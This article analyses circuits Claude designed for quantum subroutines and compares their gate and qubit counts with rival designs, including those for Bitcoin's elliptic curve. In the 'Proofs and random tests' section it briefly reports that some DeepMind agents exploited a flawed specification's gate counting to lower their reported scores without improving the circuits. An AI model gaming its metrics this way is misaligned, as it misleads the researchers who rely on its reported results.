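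Whether a circuit must store a choice depends on what the choice leaves behind. Imagine a step that adds 100 to a one-digit number if it is even and 200 if it is odd. A result of 106 can only have come from 6, and 207 only from 7, so no separate record is necessary. Now imagine a step that halves even numbers and subtracts 1 from odd ones. A result of 6 could have come from 12 or from 7, and the circuit would have to store which. (Neither step is part of divsteps.)

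Claude's new idea was to recover past choices in divsteps from the current numbers instead of storing the full history. Recovering a choice takes gates, so it isn't always worthwhile. 林 reports that the circuit recovers the choices that take few gates to recover and stores the others. Changing which choices are recovered and which are stored gives a family of circuits with different numbers of gates and qubits.

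Claude found this through mathematical analysis rather than by adjusting gates, in a search that took about 53 hours. According to Antipov, Claude's first rules for recovering the choices worked only on small examples. Claude then derived new algebraic relations and obtained a general formula, which it tested numerically and proved in Lean. The result is a formula rather than a shorter version of a known circuit, and it could be useful even if somebody else's circuit has a better score.

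### What the proof and the tests cover

The Lean proof covers the mathematics of the recovery and shows that divsteps take at most 590 rounds for any input. According to its documentation, the proof doesn't cover the complete quantum circuit or its gate and qubit counts.

The proof rules out a recovery formula that works on every example tried but fails on some other number. Mistakes in turning the formula into gates are left to the evaluator's random tests, which have a limit of 20 failures in 100,000 samples. The evaluator also counts the Toffolis and qubits directly, so the counts don't depend on the proof, whereas in Kohli's study the Lean proofs also cover a program's resource use.

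The circuit isn't meant to be right for every input. It runs 533 rounds instead of 590, and the rare inputs that need more than 533 count against the failure budget. The proof of the 590-round limit doesn't show how rare those inputs are, so the random tests are needed here too.

Running all 590 rounds instead of leaving out 57 would raise the Toffoli count by about 11%, from 4.0 million to 4.4 million, if every gate in the circuit belonged to a round. It might also take some extra qubits to store choices. The failure budget therefore improves the score, but it can't explain a severalfold gain.

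Occasional failures are acceptable for the intended use. As Schrottenloher explains, a circuit that succeeds on random inputs is good enough for Shor's algorithm.

### Three designs for 256-bit numbers

One of Claude's circuits uses 4,006,673 Toffolis and 935 qubits, according to the public results file that 林 cites. The table compares it with two designs from earlier in 2026. The Toffoli count for Luo and colleagues comes from the main term of their formula, 1,051n², where n is the number of bits.

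| Design | Toffoli count | Peak qubits | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 69 million | 835 | 57.5 billion |
| Claude | 4.0 million | 935 | 3.7 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1.9 million | 1,446 | 2.7 billion |

Claude's circuit needs 12% more qubits than the one by Luo and colleagues but about 17 times fewer Toffolis. Antipov gives the same two figures for the comparison with the most compact earlier design. Compared with Schrottenloher's circuit, Claude's needs 35% fewer qubits but more than twice as many Toffolis, and the product of the two counts is about 39% higher.

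The 17-fold figure is correct, but the comparison favors Claude's design. Luo and colleagues set out to use as few qubits as possible, and they list reducing the gate count as an open problem. Their inversion is also exact for every input, while Claude's may fail on a few. Reducing the gate count is much easier with another 100 qubits and some failures allowed.

The 39% figure may be somewhat unfair to Claude. Schrottenloher's low count is for one curve, secp256k1, which Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Its prime is very close to a power of 2, which makes remainders easier to compute. A version of the design that works for any 256-bit prime needs about 2.8 million Toffolis and the same 1,446 qubits, and the product of the two is 4.1 billion. If Claude's circuit works for any prime, this version is the fairer comparison, and Claude's product is about 8% lower.

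The comparison also depends on whether the counts include table lookups. In Shor's algorithm, one of the two points comes from a table, and Schrottenloher's counts leave out the lookups that load it. Including them adds 16 qubits and about 197,000 Toffolis. If Claude's circuit didn't need the same adjustment, this alone would reduce the 39% gap to 24%.

The allowed failure rates also differ. Schrottenloher tested each circuit on 10,000 random inputs without a failure, which shows with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 0.03% of inputs. Claude's evaluator uses 100,000 inputs and a failure threshold of 0.02%. These standards are similar, so the difference probably has little effect on the comparison.

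Gu and colleagues' task description gives no overall factor of improvement because Claude's circuit, measured by combined cost, is 15 times better than one baseline and 39% worse than another. Either number alone would be misleading, and an average would have no clear meaning.

### Circuits from a public competition

The comparison above leaves out some strong competitors. In March 2026, researchers at Google reported two point-addition circuits for secp256k1, one with 1,175 qubits and about 2.7 million Toffolis, the other with 1,425 qubits and about 2.1 million. They kept the circuits secret because of concerns about attacks, but published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that they had such circuits without revealing them.

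Gidney, who worked on that paper, writes that the team didn't expect the proofs to last the year. Elliptic-curve circuits consist of the same parts as other circuits, so a published improvement to one tends to improve the rest. Schrottenloher's open design soon reached similar counts using an idea from the Google paper on decoded quantum interferometry. That paper very probably also supplied the baseline for Claude's decoder.

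The public competition mentioned earlier, ECDSA.Fail, then led to further improvements. It scored circuits by Toffolis multiplied by qubits, as Gu and colleagues did. Long and colleagues report that the starting circuit had 3.96 million Toffolis and 2,715 qubits. Claude's circuit has almost the same Toffoli count and about a third of the qubits, so its score is about a third of the starting circuit's, but participants had already reduced the score by much more than that.

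| ECDSA.Fail circuit | Toffoli count | Peak qubits | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting circuit | 3.96 million | 2,715 | 10.75 billion |
| Best by 26 July 2026 | 1.30 million | 1,151 | 1.50 billion |
| Later improvement | 0.95 million | 1,321 | 1.26 billion |

The last of these has about a third of the combined cost of Claude's circuit. A separate competition entry uses 813 qubits, 22 fewer than the design by Luo and colleagues. Claude's circuit uses 935 qubits, which is 12% more than the Luo design but 15% more than the competition entry, the lowest reported count.

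Long and colleagues warn against reading too much into such comparisons. In their competition, one of the two points is ordinary data fixed in advance, which makes the task easier. They also count the average number of Toffolis that run, so a gate that the circuit skips half the time, depending on a measurement, counts as half a gate. They adapted their July circuit to take one point from a table in superposition, as Shor's algorithm requires. It then needed 1.68 million Toffolis instead of 1.30 million, and 11 more qubits.

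That adapted circuit failed on 191 of 100,000 random inputs. Claude's evaluator allows only 20 failures, so it would have rejected the circuit. The competition's looser limit on failures may explain some of its advantage, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

### The 893-qubit circuit

On October 14, 2026, the day before Gu and colleagues' preprint came out, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reported a point-addition circuit with 893 qubits. The circuit's Toffoli count is within Google's published limit, so it is at most about 2.7 million, whichever of Google's two circuits sets that limit.

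If the claims for this circuit hold, it beats Claude's on both measures, with 42 fewer qubits and at least 33% fewer Toffolis. Claude's 935-qubit circuit would then already have been off the trade-off frontier for secp256k1 when the preprint appeared.

The 893-qubit circuit uses only slightly fewer qubits than Claude's, but its lead in gates is large enough to allow for some differences in the task. If it took one point as fixed data, and adapting it raised its counts as much as in the example from Long and colleagues, it would need about 3.5 million Toffolis and 904 qubits, still fewer of both than Claude's. A difference in the prime could matter more. Schrottenloher's design needs about 50% more Toffolis when it has to work for any prime, and the same increase would raise the 893-qubit circuit's count from 2.7 million to about 4.0 million, almost the same as Claude's. So Claude's circuit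 is probably no longer on the frontier for Bitcoin's curve, but it may still be on the frontier for general primes.

### Seven improvements or eight

In the preprint's abstract, Gu and colleagues claim lower Toffoli and qubit counts for only seven of the eight circuits. For the eighth, they claim a substantially better trade-off for modular inversion. Anthropic's summary doesn't mention this exception. It introduces eight circuits and then states that Claude "found designs that improve on the best published circuits", which a reader could easily take to mean all eight.

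The two accounts are compatible if "improve" includes offering a useful new trade-off between gates and qubits. Claude's circuit offers one compared with the designs by Luo and colleagues and by Schrottenloher, because neither design beats it on both measures. But in the other seven tasks, "improve" means that the new circuit is better on both measures, and the shorter wording leaves out this difference. The preprint's version is more accurate, although the 893-qubit circuit weakens even the claim of a better trade-off, at least for secp256k1.

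## What the savings mean for whole algorithms and real machines

When a subroutine becomes 12 times smaller, the algorithm that contains it shrinks by less, because the rest of the algorithm stays the same size. Suppose the subroutine uses 80 of every 100 Toffolis. The new circuit cuts those 80 to 6.7, but the other 20 remain, so the total falls to 26.7, which is 3.75 times fewer. If the subroutine used no Toffolis, the total would still be 20, so the reduction can't exceed a factor of 5.

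The subroutine's share of the total can matter more than the size of the reduction. If the share is 50%, a 12-fold reduction improves the whole algorithm by a factor of 1.85, and a 39-fold reduction by only 1.95. If the share is 95%, the factors are 7.7 and 13.4.

A saving in elliptic-curve point addition carries over almost in full to Shor's algorithm for elliptic curves, because point addition accounts for nearly all of the algorithm's gates. The Reed-Solomon decoder also accounts for a large share of the gates in DQI. If its baseline was Google's 2025 circuit, as seems very likely, the decoder used about 5.1 million of the 5.72 million Toffolis in a run. Claude's circuit would cut the total to about 1.06 million, a factor of 5.4. The other steps would then use more gates than the decoder, so improving the decoder further could cut the total by at most another factor of 1.7.

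### Where the gates go in a full simulation

Google DeepMind's November 2026 study covers whole simulations as well as the arcsin subroutine. One simulation models chemical reactions driven by light by following a molecule of 47 nuclei and 187 electrons for a femtosecond. The algorithm repeats one step millions of times. Each step selects pairs of particles, weights each pair and computes 1/r, where r is the distance between the two particles. Kohli lists the T gates each part of the step needs.

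| Part of one step | Earlier design | Agents' design | T gates saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching the particles' coordinates | 46,800 | 25,102 | 21,700 |
| Preparing the weights | 22,500 | 1,256 | 21,200 |
| Computing 1/r | 19,800 | 3,060 | 16,700 |
| Whole step, including smaller parts | about 90,000 | 30,116 | about 60,000 |

The 1/r circuit became 6.5 times smaller, but that change alone would have cut the step's gate count by only 19%. The gate count for fetching the coordinates fell by less than a factor of two, yet this saved more gates because fetching had been the largest part of the step. The earlier design swapped the two particles' coordinates into fixed positions and back. The new one copies them into ancillas, which measurement can clear with few gates.

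The agents also reduced the number of steps from 8.9 million to 3.3 million. They did this by reducing the sum of the sizes of all the terms in the molecule's energy, which is proportional to the number of steps. Together with a 3% saving in qubits, the changes reduce the product of T gates and qubits by a factor of 8.2.

In a simulation of fusion fuel, a new circuit increased the computation in each step by 42% but reduced the total 11.8-fold. The earlier algorithm allowed for physically impossible arrangements of electrons, such as many electrons at a single point. The new circuit takes into account that at most two can share a point, which requires extra gates in each step but reduces the number of steps 12.8-fold. A search that scored designs only on the computation in one step would have rejected this one. Claude's eight tasks have the same limitation, because each specification fixes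 what the subroutine must compute and the score doesn't include how often an algorithm runs it.

Savings in qubits carry over differently, because an algorithm's qubit count is set by its busiest moment, not by a sum over its steps. The earlier simulation of the molecule used 6,198 qubits, and 5,616 of them held the particles' coordinates throughout. Halving the remaining working space would lower the peak by less than 5%. In DeepMind's simulation of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down many medicines, 116 of the 481 qubits stored the electrons' state, while a register holding a table of rotation angles took up 247. The agents found a way to supply the angles without that register, which reduced the total to 333 qubits.

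### Eight years of work on FeMoco

Anthropic compares Claude's gains with past progress on simulating FeMoco, an iron-sulphur cluster that also contains molybdenum. The cluster is where a bacterial enzyme turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which factories can do only at high temperature and pressure. Chemists want to know the cluster's lowest energy accurately enough to work out how the reaction proceeds. The estimated number of Toffolis needed to compute that energy fell from about 50 trillion in 2017 to about 340 million, a factor of nearly 150,000.

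Markus Reiher, Nathan Wiebe and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Microsoft made the 2017 estimate. Their algorithm divided time into short slices and applied every interaction between electrons in turn within each slice. Guang Hao Low and Isaac Chuang later developed qubitization, which loads the strengths of all the interactions into a superposition and handles the interactions together in one step. The number of steps then depends on the sum of those strengths and on the precision required.

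After that change, loading the strengths became a major part of the computation. A model of FeMoco with 54 orbitals has about a million of them, and a table lookup needs roughly one Toffoli per entry. Several groups therefore looked for ways to compress the table. A table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but if every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, 2,000 numbers can reproduce it. The tables for real molecules need sums of such products. Dominic Berry, Craig Gidney and colleagues used a factorisation of this kind in 2019. More compact ones followed in 2021, one from Vera von Burg and colleagues and another from Joonho Lee and colleagues.

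In 2025, Low and colleagues at Google combined two of these factorisations and added spectral amplification. This technique rewrites the energy so that the lowest states lie close to zero, where the algorithm needs fewer steps to measure them precisely.

Most of these savings came from describing the molecule differently, not from better circuits for a fixed calculation. That makes FeMoco an imperfect precedent for Claude's results, which all start from a fixed specification. DeepMind's agents faced the same kind of restriction on P450, because the researchers fixed the factorisation in advance. Kohli acknowledges that fixing it rules out the type of advance behind much of the recent progress. The FeMoco history does show that gains from separate ideas can multiply, so a better subroutine may add to the savings from a better description of the molecule.

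### From logical counts to physical machines

The design with the fewest Toffolis may be a poor choice for a real machine. In May 2026, Low and colleagues re-examined their minimum-Toffoli design for FeMoco. Storing its 108 qubits of electron data would take about 169,000 physical qubits, but the rest of the computation would need another 3 million. They then looked for circuits and layouts that use a physical machine more efficiently. A qubit-hour in the table means one physical qubit in use for an hour.

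| FeMoco design | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, fewest Toffolis | 3.2 million | 3 hours | 8.6 |
| New, fewest qubits | 89,000 | under a month | 60 |
| New, intermediate | 200,000 | under a day | 4.5 |
| New, fewest qubit-hours | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours | 1.3 |

Low and colleagues report a 36-fold reduction in space with one design and a 6.6-fold reduction in space-time volume with another. Space-time volume is the number of qubits multiplied by the running time. The 89,000-qubit design saves the most space, but its space-time volume is seven times that of the old design.

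Some of the improvement comes from layout. Logical qubits on a flat grid need room around them to interact, but idle ones can sit closer together. Low and colleagues put idle qubits in "cold storage", which holds up to 4.5 times as many in the same area but takes longer to access. A peak-qubit count doesn't distinguish idle qubits from active ones, so two circuits that each use 900 logical qubits could need very different numbers of physical qubits if most are idle in one and active in the other.

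Running time depends on how many Toffolis can run at once and on how fast the machine can supply magic states. Suppose a hypothetical circuit A has 1 million Toffolis that must run one after another, and a hypothetical circuit B has 1.5 million that can run in groups of ten. If each Toffoli takes 10 microseconds and the machine can supply only one magic state in that time, A finishes in 10 seconds and B in 15. With ten times the supply, A still takes 10 seconds but B takes 1.5. Supplying magic states faster takes more physical qubits, so which circuit is better depends on how much of the machine the designer sets aside for making them.

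Using fewer gates also slightly reduces the error correction an algorithm needs. In Low and colleagues' simulations, raising the code distance by 1 makes errors in a stored logical qubit about four times rarer. An algorithm one-twelfth as long can tolerate 12 times the error rate per step, so the code distance can be about 2 lower. Going from distance 27 to 25 reduces the standard requirement from 1,568 physical qubits per logical qubit to 1,352, or 14%.

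All these estimates assume hardware that does not yet exist at this scale. Low and colleagues assume one error in every thousand operations, error checks every microsecond and a 10-microsecond delay when a gate depends on an earlier measurement. Slower hardware would lengthen the running times, and noisier hardware would need more physical qubits.

### Proofs and random tests

Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) announced DeepMind's results on November 23 in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*. The number of T gates multiplied by the number of qubits fell 11.8-fold for the fusion simulation, 8.2-fold for the light-driven molecule and 2.5-fold for P450. These figures cover the main quantum calculation in each case, so they are closer to whole-algorithm savings than Claude's are. But they leave out some work, such as preparing the starting state. For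 P450, an imperfect starting state would also mean repeating the calculation. If half the attempts found the right energy level, it would take two runs on average.

The baselines are fairly strict. The researchers updated the published designs for the molecule and for P450 with later improvements, many by the original designers. Against the original designs, the gains would have been about 11-fold for the molecule and about 5-fold for P450. The arcsin comparison is less strict. Kohli notes that a recent circuit for 1/√x could reduce the resources that baseline needs by up to a factor of three, which would lower the 290-fold gain to roughly 100-fold.

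DeepMind's simulation circuits turn a single bit pattern into a superposition of many, so Claude's evaluator, which follows one pattern at a time, could not have tested them. DeepMind's researchers instead wrote each task as a Lean file with blanks for the circuit, its resource count and the proofs. The agents filled in the blanks. A separate program then checked the proofs and confirmed that nobody had changed the original statement or added assumptions.

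Such a proof covers every input that the specification allows. For the arcsin circuit, that means every combination of a 25-bit input and a 25-bit output register, about 10^15 cases. Random tests can't give that guarantee, but they take seconds and need no new mathematics, so a search can try far more designs. They also suit tasks with a failure budget.

Neither method protects against a badly written task. In DeepMind's study, some agents exploited the way a specification counted Toffolis to lower the reported count without improving the circuit. Their proofs were valid under the flawed specification, which the researchers had to correct. An evaluator that miscounted gates could be exploited in the same way.

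A proof can also establish that a circuit exists without listing all of its gates. The simulation of the molecule includes more than 3 million rotations, and nobody has yet calculated their angles. The proof shows only that suitable angles exist and gives an upper limit on the number of T gates they need. The same is true of the baseline. Claude's circuits are complete lists of gates, so anyone can run them through a simulator and count the Toffolis.

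### How far away useful machines are

Kohli cites a projection that early error-corrected computers will be able to run about a million operations, compared with the 10^9 to 10^15 that many promising applications need. Even after the agents' improvements, the P450 calculation needs 1.3 billion T gates. Ordinary computers can now solve the simplified 58-orbital model it uses. The unanswered question about the enzyme depends on orbitals the model leaves out, so a useful calculation would have to be larger.

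DQI comes closer, at about 1.06 million Toffolis with Claude's decoder. That total excludes the easier gates, which can also fail. The algorithm also still needs nearly 1,900 logical qubits, unless the new decoder substantially lowers the peak qubit count. At 500 physical qubits per logical qubit, it would need about 950,000 physical qubits, while today's machines have at most thousands.

Anthropic writes that practical quantum computers "could arrive sooner than previously anticipated" because of such improvements. This is reasonable if hardware keeps improving, since a smaller circuit can run on an earlier machine. But the eight circuits alone don't support a particular date, and 林 points out that the results are resource estimates, not tests on quantum hardware.

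Other researchers' comments so far are brief, appear mostly in papers on similar work, and don't amount to an independent audit of the eight circuits. Crichigno and Flammia describe a study that matches Gu and colleagues' and agree with its premise that agents' circuits can be trusted when ordinary computers can check them. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* notes that two recent studies of this type count Toffolis and logical qubits but leave fault tolerance for later. Kohli cites earlier work on a circuit for arcsin(c/x), apparently Claude's HHL task, and notes that this circuit accepts only a restricted range of inputs, whereas DeepMind's arcsin circuit covers the full range from −1 to 1.

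Some evidence suggests that the method also works on other problems. *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design* (2026) uses Gu and colleagues' workflow to design circuits for pricing derivatives, which are financial contracts whose value depends on other assets. One of Claude's circuits in that paper uses 13,661 Toffolis and 524 qubits, and its combined cost is lower than the reference design's by a factor of 1.31. This reduction is far smaller than the 12-fold to 39-fold reductions reported for the decoder and the two numerical functions. It also applies only to the arithmetic, so the saving for the full pricing algorithm would be smaller still.
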